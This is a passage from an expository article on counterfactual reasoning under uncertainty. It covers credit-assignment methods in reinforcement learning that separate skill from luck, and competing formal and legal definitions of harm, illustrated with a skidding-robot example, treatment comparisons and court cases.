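These bounds assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) drops this assumption and gives each probability a confidence interval calculated from recorded runs. The upper bound is then the highest plausible q divided by the lowest plausible p. For example, if the chance of a skid is between 0.08 and 0.12 on the bridge and between 0.01 and 0.03 on the detour, a robot that skidded on the bridge would have skidded on the detour too with probability at most 0.03/0.08 = 0.375, compared with 0.2 when the probabilities are known exactly.

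The test of the method used episodes from a poor policy to estimate the average reward of a better policy, whose true average was 333. The table shows the average bounds in the less random GridWorld.

| Source of the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 recorded runs | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 recorded runs | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 recorded runs | 241 | 389 | 148 |
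| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data narrows the range towards 138 but no further. The remaining uncertainty is about the noise model, and more runs of the same kind cannot reduce it.

In these tests, choosing the wrong noise model usually reduced the worst-case reward more than estimating the probabilities did. With 100,000 runs, the worst-case reward in Frozen Lake was 34.6, almost the same as the 34.7 with exact probabilities. Actions chosen with the Gumbel-max model, using the same data, scored −4.8. In Aircraft, the worst-case reward was −24.6 with estimated probabilities, −11.1 with exact probabilities, and −78.3 for the actions chosen with the Gumbel-max model.

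The same paper looks for the fewest changed actions that would have guaranteed a sufficiently good average result. In one GridWorld episode, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most counterfactual runs, but it would not have reached the goal in any of them. With two changes, it would have reached the goal in over 60% of runs. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary, which could make an agent's failure look easier to avoid than it was.

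### Should these answers affect blame?

De Lara recounts that the statistician Philip Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" in 2000 and wanted causal analysis to do without them. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call it "dangerously misguided" to choose a patient's treatment based partly on what would have happened under the treatment not given.

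The robot's case supports them. Switching from the detour to the bridge would prevent 0, 180 or 200 skids in 10,000 mornings, depending on the noise model, and cause 800, 980 or 1,000 new ones. Every model therefore gives a net increase of 800 skids, so the detour is the better choice under all three. If an inspector blamed the robot for skidding on the detour because the causes of skids on the two routes might be opposed, that blame would rest on the inspector's own assumption.

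Defenders of counterfactuals reply that people may care about more than the net result. Someone might think it worse to cause a skid on a morning that would have been safe than to fail to prevent one, and would need to know the separate numbers. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) argues that such preferences can be coherent, and that statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to value. De Lara adds that several definitions of harm, credit and fairness rely on counterfactuals. These are good reasons to ask how much the slippery mornings overlap, but we still don't know the answer.

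Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects the assumption that the actual world fixes a single result for every action not taken. On this view, if skids are truly random, nothing about the detour that morning determined whether taking the bridge would have led to a skid, so the right answer is 10% and nothing is missing from it. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) traces the idea of counterfactuals with random outcomes to epidemiology in the late 1980s.

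Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, applies this view to language models that generate their words at random. To find out what a model might have replied to a different prompt, one can just run it on that prompt. Other researchers instead use the Gumbel-max method, which keeps the new reply close to the original. Beckers accepts that this is useful for some purposes, but points out that it hinders the search for small changes to a prompt that would have changed the reply.

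Beckers thinks the standard approach suits hidden causes and the newer one suits real chance. A skid probably has hidden causes, since the ice or oil is there before the robot arrives. The 10% answer for the cyclist is therefore harder to defend.

*Responsibility and blame* defines the degree of blame relative to what the agent believed beforehand, including its uncertainty about how the world works. Under this definition, a member of a firing squad who fires the only live bullet, but is certain it is a blank, is fully responsible for the death but not to blame for it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) bases blame on how likely another action was to improve the outcome, and lowers the blame if that action would have been burdensome.

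The robot on the detour did nothing wrong by any of these standards. Its excess risk was zero, which can be calculated without a noise model. The counterfactual matters more for questions such as who should pay for the injury. For the accident on the bridge, the probability that the detour would have prevented it is at least 0.78, which would satisfy a court that requires only that prevention was more likely than not. For the skid on the detour, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, which cannot support a finding either way. An investigator would do better to look for a record of the hidden cause, such as the temperature or the gritting truck's route that morning, than to choose a noise model.

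## Value estimates that use hindsight

A temperature record can show how lucky the robot was on a particular morning, and learning programs can use similar clues. An action's advantage is a difference between averages, and a program needs many episodes to estimate it because each result includes all the luck of its episode. The habitual robot causes harm on 7.5% of its bridge trips and 2.3% of its detours. A program that only counted accidents would need about 140 trips by each route before this difference reached two standard errors. Later events in an episode often reveal some of the luck, for example that the bridge was icy. Using this information, a program can judge the earlier choice from fewer episodes, as long as it does not count the effects of the choice as luck.

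### Weighting an action by what followed

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and work out how likely the agent was to have taken each action, given what followed. Let η(a|s,y) be this **hindsight probability** for action a in state s, given that the agent was in state y a certain number of steps later. Bayes' rule gives

η(a|s,y) / π(a|s) = P(y|s,a) / P(y|s).

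Here P(y|s,a) is the chance of reaching y after action a, and P(y|s) is the chance of reaching it when the agent chooses by its usual policy. A ratio above 1 means the action made y more likely, a ratio below 1 means it made y less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 means it did not change the likelihood of y.

The habitual robot takes the bridge half the time. It skids on the bridge in 5% of all trips and on the detour in 1%, so the probability that it took the bridge, given a skid, is 0.05/0.06 = 0.83. Dividing by the prior probability of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.67.

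| What followed | Ratio for the bridge | Ratio for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Skid | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Firm ground | 0.957 | 1.043 |

The usual formula for an action's value adds up the rewards in all later states, weighted by P(y|s,a). Replacing this weight with P(y|s) times the ratio gives

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + E_π[Σₖ (η(a|s,sₖ) / π(a|s)) rₖ],

where the sum runs over the later steps k. If harm counts as 1, the value for the bridge is 0.06 × 1.67 × 0.66 + 0.94 × 0.957 × 0.01 = 0.075, which matches the direct calculation.

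The average now covers every episode, whichever action the agent took first. When the robot takes the bridge, skids and hits someone, the program adds 1.67 accidents to its tally for the bridge and 0.33 to its tally for the detour. An ordinary average for the detour would leave this trip out.

To get the advantage, the program subtracts 1 from each ratio, so rewards that the action did not affect contribute nothing. On firm ground, for example, the probability of harm is 0.01 whatever the robot does, so a collision there has a ratio of 1 for every available action and does not lower the advantage of any of them.

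The cyclist cannot tell from the ratio whether the bridge would have been safe on the same morning, because the ratio depends only on the two skid rates, 0.10 and 0.02. It is the same whether the skids have shared, separate or opposed causes.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a version that conditions on the final return z instead of a later state:

A^π(s,a) = E[(1 − π(a|s) / η(a|s,z)) z | s,a].

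Given that harm occurred, the probability that the habitual robot took the bridge is 0.0375/0.049 = 0.765. The factor in brackets is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.765 = 0.347. Each accident on a bridge trip counts as about a third of an accident against the choice of the bridge, and 0.075 × 0.347 gives the advantage calculated earlier, 0.026 in units of harm. This version uses only the result of the episode, so it treats an accident on firm ground like one after a skid, although the bridge makes only the skid more likely.

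Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small tasks, with 100 training runs for each. In one task, the first choice decided the final reward, but the agent first passed through a series of identical-looking states with random rewards. The state-based version handled this noise best. The return-based version did about as well as ordinary training, because it had to learn the distribution of the noise. In another task, two actions usually led to different states with similar, noisy rewards. Both versions learned faster than ordinary training when the agent could see which state it had reached, but only the return-based version still helped when the agent could not see this.

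In practice, the program has to learn the hindsight probabilities, and they change whenever the policy does. Suppose the robot improves and takes the bridge on only 10% of trips. The correct ratio for the bridge after a skid is then 3.6, but a program that still used the old hindsight probability of 0.83 would calculate 8.3. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, found that learned hindsight estimates tended to lag behind a changing policy. With perfect hindsight probabilities, the method clearly outperformed ordinary training on every task in the thesis. Giving the estimator extra episodes from a different policy could make its estimates worse.

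### Baselines that include luck

Many training methods make an action more or less likely in proportion to the return minus a baseline, a number that is usually the value of the state. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) improves the baseline with information that becomes available only later.

They give the example of Alice, who is learning football and joins a game with children she has never met. She makes mistakes, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Alice had no reason to expect either result, so her baseline is 0, and the win reinforces everything she did, including the mistakes. Alice's play did not affect Megan's ability, so Alice can include that ability in the baseline after the game. If teams with Megan win 95% of their games, the new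 baseline is 0.9, and only 0.1 is left to reinforce Alice's actions.

If Φ is the information from hindsight, the credit for an action becomes G − V^π(s,Φ), where V^π(s,Φ) is the average return from state s among episodes with that value of Φ. This is safe only if Φ contains no information about the action. Suppose Φ records whether the robot skidded. Among trips with a skid, the average harm is 0.66, and among trips without one it is 0.01. The average credit for the bridge is then

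0.10 × (0.66 − 0.66) + 0.90 × (0.01 − 0.01) = 0.

The detour also gets zero, so the program rates the routes as equally dangerous. This is wrong because skids depend partly on the route, and the baseline has subtracted the route's effect along with the luck. Mesnard and colleagues compare the result to "learned helplessness", because the agent attributes everything to chance.

Now suppose that Φ records whether the bridge was icy, that ice on one morning in ten causes all the skids there, and that the robot chose its route without knowing about the ice. On icy mornings, the probability of harm is 0.66 on the bridge and 0.023 on the detour, so the baseline is 0.3415. On dry mornings it is 0.01 on the bridge and 0.023 on the detour, so the baseline is 0.0165. The average credit for the bridge is

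0.1 × (0.66 − 0.3415) + 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.0165) = 0.026,

which is the correct advantage. The ice is independent of the route, so the baseline subtracts the same average amount from both routes and the difference between them survives. The variance of the credit falls by about a fifth, from 0.0466 to 0.0371. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if Φ is independent of the action, given the state, the training signal is unbiased and the variance of the credit is never higher than with the ordinary baseline.

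Mesnard and colleagues also show that when Φ does depend on the action, multiplying the baseline by π(a|s)/P(a|s,Φ) corrects for it. With this weight, even the information about skids gives the correct 0.026. Both versions of hindsight credit assignment are special cases of this correction. But the weights can add noise, so they prefer to enforce independence between Φ and the action.

Their program learns Φ with three neural networks. The first takes the whole episode as input and produces Φ, the second uses Φ to predict the return, and the third predicts the agent's action from the state and Φ. Training rewards the first network for making the return easier to predict and penalises it if the third network predicts the action better than the policy's own probabilities would allow.

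One of their tests was a small world with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room and ten apples in the second. In the third, it earns 1 point for opening a door if it has the key. In each episode, the apples are randomly worth either 1 point each or 10 points each. The table shows the credit for picking up the key in episodes where the agent collects every apple. The ordinary baseline is 55, the average of the two possible apple totals, 10 and 100.

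| Episode | Credit with the ordinary baseline | Credit with apple values in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door, valuable apples | 46 | 1 |
| No key, valuable apples | 45 | 0 |
| Key and door, cheap apples | −44 | 1 |
| No key, cheap apples | −45 | 0 |

The key is worth 1 point, but with the ordinary baseline this is very hard to detect next to the 90-point difference in the apples. An agent with that baseline needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. The new method solved the task much faster and did better than both versions of hindsight credit assignment. When every apple was worth 1 point, it did as well as ordinary training, while the two older hindsight methods had difficulty.

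Another test combined up to six tasks within each episode, with rewards from 2 to 100. The new method learned all of them in under 500 million steps. Ordinary training had reliably learned only the two tasks with the largest rewards, even after 2 billion steps.

The independence condition mattered in practice. In a simpler test, the agent had to match a number, and random noise affected its reward. The new method was largely unaffected by strong noise, but did worse than usual when there was almost none. The learned Φ still contained a little information about the action, so the program attributed some of what the agent had done to chance. Weakening the penalty for containing this information made performance much worse.

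### One branch of skill and one of luck

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, argue that hindsight methods still confuse skill with luck. In their test task, an agent that chooses every action at random first picks one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a fair coin decides regardless of the action. They think the last action on the luck branch should get no credit, and the first action should get more credit when the agent wins on the skill branch than when it takes the luck branch.

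None of the earlier methods compared met both conditions. The plain advantage correctly assigns zero to the last action on the luck branch, but it also assigns zero to the first action on both branches, because a random agent wins half the time on either. Hindsight does not help with the first action, because a reward of 1 is equally common on both branches and observing it leaves the probability of the skill branch at 0.5. The state-based version of hindsight fails too, because both branches end in the same final observation.

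The criticism about the last action is weaker. Li and colleagues list the ratio η/π as the credit that hindsight credit assignment gives, and this ratio is 1 for an irrelevant action. But the advantage formulas of Harutyunyan and colleagues turn a ratio of 1 into zero credit, so on the luck branch the return-based formula gives the last action zero, as the plain advantage does.

Zero is also a defensible answer for the first action, because an agent that will choose its last action at random gains nothing by entering the skill branch. That branch is better only for an agent that will choose well once there, which a different baseline policy can represent. If a reward of 0 counts as harm, the lowest achievable probability of harm is 0 on the skill branch and 0.5 on the luck branch, so choosing the luck branch has an excess risk of 0.5.

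Li and colleagues instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, and treat the agent's actions as the players. A simulator replays the episode with some of the actions redrawn from a baseline policy, and the change in the result measures what those actions contributed together. The results below are for a win on the skill branch, with the random policy as the baseline.

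| Actions redrawn | Average result | Loss compared with the actual win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the first action is redrawn and then the last, each redraw lowers the value by 0.25. In the opposite order, redrawing the last action lowers it by 0.5 and redrawing the first lowers it no further. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving the first action 0.125 and the last action 0.375. On the luck branch, both actions get zero on average over the two results of the coin. The method passes the test because it values the first action in combination with the last action the agent happened to choose.

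If a replay reaches the same state and takes the same action as the recorded episode, the simulator reuses the recorded result. Otherwise it draws a new one. This assumes that the exogenous noise is independent for different states and actions. Li and colleagues point out that any Markov decision process has a causal model of this kind, so the assumption does not rule out any environment or change which policy is best.

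It answers the cyclist's question about the bridge only by assuming that the noise on the two roads is independent. That assumption gives a 10% chance of a skid on the bridge, even if cold weather causes the skids on both roads and the right answer is 100%.

The rule can even affect the result of the skill-and-luck test. Suppose the coin lands after the last action. A replay with a different last action then involves a new coin, so in a lucky win the last action gets a credit of about 0.19, and in an unlucky loss it gets −0.19. If the coin lands before the last action, the credit is zero in both cases. The average is zero either way, so training still moves the policy in the right direction. But an investigator who applied the method to one lucky win could end up praising an action that made no difference. (In the version that Li and colleagues used for training, the luck branch pays out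 at the second step, long before the last action.)

That version had 100 steps. Without added noise, several of the ten other methods matched or beat the new one. With noise of standard deviation 3 in every reward, the new method did best. In a simpler task, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in all 1,000 training runs, while the standard methods REINFORCE and PPO succeeded in about 58% and 5%.

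The replays add simulated steps to each episode. With one replay per episode, the new method still needed about half as many simulated steps as PPO in the simpler task. In a harder task with 16 replays per episode, it learned from fewer episodes but did not reduce the total number of simulated steps. It also needs a simulator that can restart from an earlier state, whereas the hindsight methods can learn from ordinary episodes.

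The credit each step gets also depends on the baseline policy. Li and colleagues applied their method to a successful 13-step episode in which an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a random policy as the baseline, nearly all the steps got similar credit, but the steps after the door got almost none when the baseline policy could already walk to the goal but ignored walls.

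### Copying lucky successes

The return-based hindsight probability η(a|s,z) is useful as a weight but can be a bad policy. Even so, a popular way to learn from recorded episodes uses it as a policy. Programs such as Decision Transformer learn to predict which action the recorded agent took, given the state and the return that followed. The user then asks for a high return, and the program takes the actions that the recorded agent usually took before a high return.

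*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 10 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Every recorded episode with a return of 100 contains the gamble, so a program asked for a return of 100 gambles every time and gets an average return of 1.

The fault can also occur with less extreme requests. In an example from *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), the recorded agent chose equally often among three actions. The first always returns 1. The second is a gamble that returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that never returns exactly 1. Among the episodes with a return of 1, two-thirds contain the safe action and one-third contain the losing gamble. A program asked for a return of 1 copies this mixture, so its average return is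 (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

Selecting for safety can fail in the same way. Suppose a new robot copies only the harmless episodes of the habitual robot. It still takes the bridge on 48.6% of trips, down from 50%, because most bridge trips end well. It improves more in skids, accelerating in 6% of them instead of 20%. But its harm probability falls only from 0.049 to 0.046, while the safest policy would achieve 0.0218. A language-model agent trained only on its successful runs would have a similar problem if its tools sometimes failed at random, because its training data would include risky steps that happened to work.

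Paster and colleagues prove that the program can consistently achieve a requested target only if selecting the episodes that reached it leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Selecting harmless episodes changes them. The true chance of a skid on the bridge is 10%, but among harmless bridge trips it is only 3.7%. The new robot is therefore copying behaviour from trips in which skids were rarer than they will be when it acts.

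The remedy is to remove luck from the target for imitation while keeping information about the agent's actions. This reverses the condition for hindsight baselines, which may contain luck but no information about the action. Paster and colleagues train a network to group episodes so that knowing an episode's group does not help predict the next state, then label each episode with its group's average return. In their gambling example, the groups can be the three actions. Every episode with the losing gamble is then labeled −2.5, even if it returned 1, so a request for a return of 1 leads only to the safe action.

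The table shows the best average scores in three tasks, where the maximum possible score is 1. CQL is a standard method that learns action values from recorded episodes.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Labels from group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random-moving element | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

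Yang and colleagues object that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, so the program may learn an unhelpful mixture of both. Their method replaces the return with a learned code for the rest of the episode. The code must have zero mutual information with each reward and each next state, given everything up to and including the preceding action. It can therefore describe the agent's future actions but not its luck. An earlier approach limited the total amount of information in the code. This removes information about actions as well as luck, so tightening the limit to exclude luck also makes the agent's behaviour less varied.

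To act, the program draws many possible codes, estimates the average return for each and follows the best one. Between the gamble and the sure 10, the program takes the 10, because the code for gambling has an estimated return of only 1. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their constraint, a program asked for a high return achieves it on average. Their method performed much better than Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

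## Harm caused by the agent

Training methods estimate how much an action changes the average result. The same estimate gives a simple test of harm, in which an agent caused harm if its action raised the probability of a bad outcome. By this test, taking the bridge instead of the detour is harmful, because it raises the probability of harm from 0.0218 to 0.069. But the test can miss harm, because the deaths an action prevents can offset the deaths it causes.

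### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment. The table shows what happens to 100 patients if a patient's response to each treatment is independent of whether the patient would recover without treatment.

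| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Survive either way | 50 | 40 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments save 30 lives on balance, so the average-effect test cannot distinguish them. But treatment 2 kills ten people who would have recovered if their doctor had done nothing.

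Richens and colleagues define **counterfactual harm** to capture this difference. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action ā, with the exogenous noise held fixed. If U measures how good a result is for the person affected, the harm done by action a with result y is

h(a,y) = E[max(0, U(Y_ā) − U(y)) | a,y],

where Y_ā is the result that the default action would have had in the same episode. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the default would have turned out better. Averaging over the possible results gives the expected harm before the agent acts. If a death counts as a loss of 1 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Reversing the subtraction gives the expected benefit, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2.

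Richens and colleagues prove that an action's average effect, compared with the default, always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so excess risk is also a net figure. With the detour as the default, the bridge's excess risk of 0.0472 already subtracts the accidents that taking the bridge would have prevented. Its counterfactual harm is between 0.0472 and 0.069, depending on how the noise on the two routes is related, and no experiment can determine that relationship. Treatment 2's harm of 0.1 is uncertain for the same reason. It would be 0 if all the patients who are allergic to the drug would have died without it, and 0.2 if they would all have recovered.

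An agent can give harm extra weight by maximising U − λh instead of U. For example, a doctor who had only treatment 2 would still use it unless λ was above 3, which would mean that one death caused outweighs four deaths prevented. Dawid and Senn, who oppose using counterfactuals to choose treatments, would keep λ at zero.

### Why ordinary objectives can fail

Most learning agents maximise the average of a score that depends on the situation, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues call this a "factual" objective. An agent with such an objective can sometimes act as if it were averse to causing harm. For instance, a designer could score a death after treatment 2 lower than a death after treatment 1, and the agent would then choose treatment 1.

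Suppose the drugs' effects are then swapped, so that treatment 1 kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 kills none. The recovery rates are still equal, but the designer's penalty now leads the agent to choose the drug that kills people who would have lived. Retraining on new data does not help, because the fault is in the objective.

Richens and colleagues prove that every factual objective has this weakness under certain conditions. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has lower expected harm and an expected result that is at least as good. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others. The person's preferences must also depend on outcomes, meaning that the best result of any of these actions is better than the worst result of any other. No hidden factor may influence both the agent's choice and the outcome. If these conditions hold, then for any factual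 objective there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions after which a policy that maximises the objective is strictly harmful.

The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. An agent that maximises U − λh, with any positive λ, never chooses a strictly harmful action in any environment. However, it needs the correct causal model of each new environment, including the parts that experiments cannot reveal.

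In another example, an agent can confuse environmental chance with harm it causes. Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the trade, because it penalizes the trade for the market variance that was already there. It multiplies the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is larger. An assistant that instead subtracts harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once the weight on harm, λ, is above about 12. With a lower λ, it multiplies the investment by 20.

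Richens and colleagues also applied their penalty to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. The average effect was greatest at 19.3 mg a day. A lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. These figures assume that the model correctly describes how the same patient would respond to different doses, which a trial cannot measure.

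### A default outcome instead of a default action

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) objects to measuring harm by comparison with a default action. Suppose a doctor treats a patient according to the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero, because the doctor took the default action. But the doctor did harm the patient, even if nobody would blame the doctor.

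Their own account uses a **default utility**, d, which is the level of wellbeing the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up worse off than d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" here means **actual causation**. To test for it, the analyst changes the action and checks whether the outcome changes, and may hold other facts as they actually were.

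*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adds a measure of how much harm was done. If the actual outcome has utility u, the alternative outcome has utility u′ and the default utility is d, the harm is the smaller of d and u′, minus u. When several alternatives would have been better, the harm is the largest of these differences. Taking recovery as the default, Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die after it and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. Treatment 2 harms 20%, because it kills everyone who dies after taking it, including those whom the disease would have killed.

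| Option | Chance of death | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm with recovery as the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

(The 46% follows from the same rule: of the 50% who die untreated, at least one of the drugs would have saved 92%.)

The last row illustrates Beckers and colleagues' main objection to the rival account. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody causes no harm, which makes neglect look better than treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the right comparison for a negligent doctor is the standard treatment.

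They object in turn that the 16% figure counts treatment 1 as harmful whenever it was not the best drug for the patient in hindsight. On either account, treatment 1 harmed nobody before treatment 2 existed. On the account of Beckers and colleagues, inventing treatment 2 made treatment 1 harmful, although treatment 1's effects had not changed. This seems wrong for a doctor who cannot tell in advance which drug a patient needs.

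The default utility can also reverse which option is less harmful. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a patient can stay on medication, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that either cures (utility 1) or kills (utility 0). Suppose 10% of patients die from the operation. If the default is perfect health, the expected harm is 0.5 for the medication and 0.1 for the operation. If the default is 0.5 because the patient has grown used to the medication, the medication does no harm and the operation has an expected harm of 0.05.

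### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose a robot knocks down a cyclist whom a second robot, unable to stop, would have hit a moment later. Braking would not have spared the cyclist, so the first robot's counterfactual harm is zero. Its excess risk is also zero, because every action available to it would have led to an injury. Yet the first robot injured the cyclist. Philosophers call this kind of case **pre-emption**.

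Both accounts can handle this case by holding fixed the fact that the second robot did not hit the cyclist. If the analyst then changes only what the first robot did, the cyclist is unhurt, so the first robot did harm. Actual causation allows this step automatically. Richens and colleagues need a second version of their definition, which counts only effects along chosen causal paths. Here they would leave out the path through the second robot's behaviour.

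Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom, since there is no rule for choosing the paths. Richens and colleagues think the freedom is necessary. In one of their examples, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, so Alice shoots him and he dies painlessly. The causal structure is the same, but Alice seems to have harmed Bob only in the first case, so no formula based only on the causal structure can give both answers.

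They also argue that actual causation finds harm where there is none. In one example, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier only if the officer had tried, and another shoots only if the officer does not. The second sharpshooter kills the soldier, whom the officer could not have saved. But if the analyst holds fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. This is a serious problem for using actual causation to judge an agent, because the result depends on a rescue that could never have happened.

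### Removing a chance of rescue

An agent can also make things worse without causing the original injury. Suppose a robot parks across a road and delays an ambulance, which lowers an injured cyclist's chance of survival from 42% to 25%, and the cyclist dies.

If the default action is to leave the road clear and the default utility is survival, both accounts agree that the robot harmed the cyclist if and only if a prompt ambulance would have saved them. If a delay never saves anyone, then out of 100 such cyclists, 25 survive despite the delay, 17 die because of it, and 58 would have died anyway. The expected harm is therefore 0.17. If a cyclist has died, the probability that the delay caused the death is 17/75, or about 0.23.

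The accounts differ more if the robot drives past without calling for help. Richens and colleagues consider this harmless if driving past is the default, and harmful if the robot had a duty to call. Beckers and colleagues adjust the default utility instead. For example, they think a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in European countries where they don't.

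Measuring harm against a single default utility can give the wrong result when two people's actions affect a third. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The robbery counts as harm only if the default utility is higher than Bob's utility after it. But by that standard Alice has harmed Bob too, even though she owed him nothing. If harm is instead measured against a default action for each person, only Eve has harmed Bob.

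Courts face the same problem when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). Dr Scott wrongly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. Based on statistics from other patients, the chance of surviving for ten years without the disease was 42% with prompt treatment and 25% after the delay. English courts usually ask what would probably have happened without the negligence, and treat anything more likely than not as certain. Gregg's chance was below 50% even with prompt treatment, so he could not show that it would probably have saved him. Black reports in *Ghost of a chance* that the judges rejected his claim by three to two.

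Lord Nicholls, dissenting, argued that losing a 45% prospect of recovery is as real a loss as losing a 55% one. He accepted the logic of the objection that paying for statistical chances gives too little to the patients whom the delay hurt and too much to the others. But he thought statistics could be the only evidence a court would ever have.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court took the opposite view in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), treating the lost chance itself as the injury. A doctor had failed for about three years to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer. The jury put the full damages for his death at $875,000 and his original chance of survival at 37.5%, and awarded the product, $328,125. The court limited this loss-of-chance doctrine to medical negligence. According to the state's jury instructions, *Loss of Chance*, a jury can find a doctor liable for causing a death or for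 reducing the chance of survival, but not both.

The Massachusetts rule is close to penalizing an agent for its excess risk. It also avoids a gap in the traditional rule, under which delays could kill 17 of a hundred patients like Gregg without anyone being able to prove that a delay killed a particular patient. If a robot regularly blocks ambulances, the number of deaths it causes is clear even if nobody can tell which patients would have lived.

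### Training vehicles to do no harm

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) used counterfactual harm to train simulated vehicles. They compared the agent with a default policy because, for a moving vehicle, a default policy is easier to specify than a default utility.

A common way to train an agent under a safety limit is to subtract a penalty for violations and keep raising it until the agent stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is zero crashes, but in one episode out of ten a vehicle starts too fast and too close to a wall to stop. Even a perfect driver would crash in these episodes, so the penalty keeps rising indefinitely. Eventually it far outweighs the reward for reaching the goal, and learning becomes unstable.

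Designers often avoid this by starting every episode from an easy position, but the agent then gets little practice in dangerous ones. They could also allow the agent as many violations, on average, as the default policy commits. That limit is achievable, but an agent can meet it by causing new crashes in some situations while preventing them in others.

Vaskov and colleagues instead made the comparison at each state the agent visited. They ran the default policy from that state with the same noise and penalised the agent only if its violation was worse than the default policy's. An agent that copies the default policy does no harm by this measure, so an agent can always meet the limit.

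In one task, a rover had to drive through a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip. Its default was to brake as hard as possible and steer towards the centre. In the other, a tractor had to park a trailer, and the default was to brake hard without turning the wheel. For 50% of the starting positions in the rover task and 22% in the parking task, the default could not prevent a violation. The table shows how often the trained agents did harm, compared with the default, in tests from 20,000 random starting positions.

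| What the training limited | Rover | Tractor-trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation, with easy starts only | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Chance of a violation, compared with the default's overall average | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Average violation, compared with the default's at each state | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Probability of counterfactual harm | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Amount of counterfactual harm | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Compared with the best ordinary limit, the best version reduced harm from 0.04 to 0.02 in the rover task and from 0.16 to 0.11 in the parking task. It also reached the goal safely more often than any other method. But the best version was different in each task, and the other version did slightly worse than the best ordinary limit. Limiting the probability of harm worked poorly for parking because violations there counted for more at higher speeds. The agent could avoid all harm only by braking as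 hard as possible, which an agent that chooses its actions partly at random rarely does.

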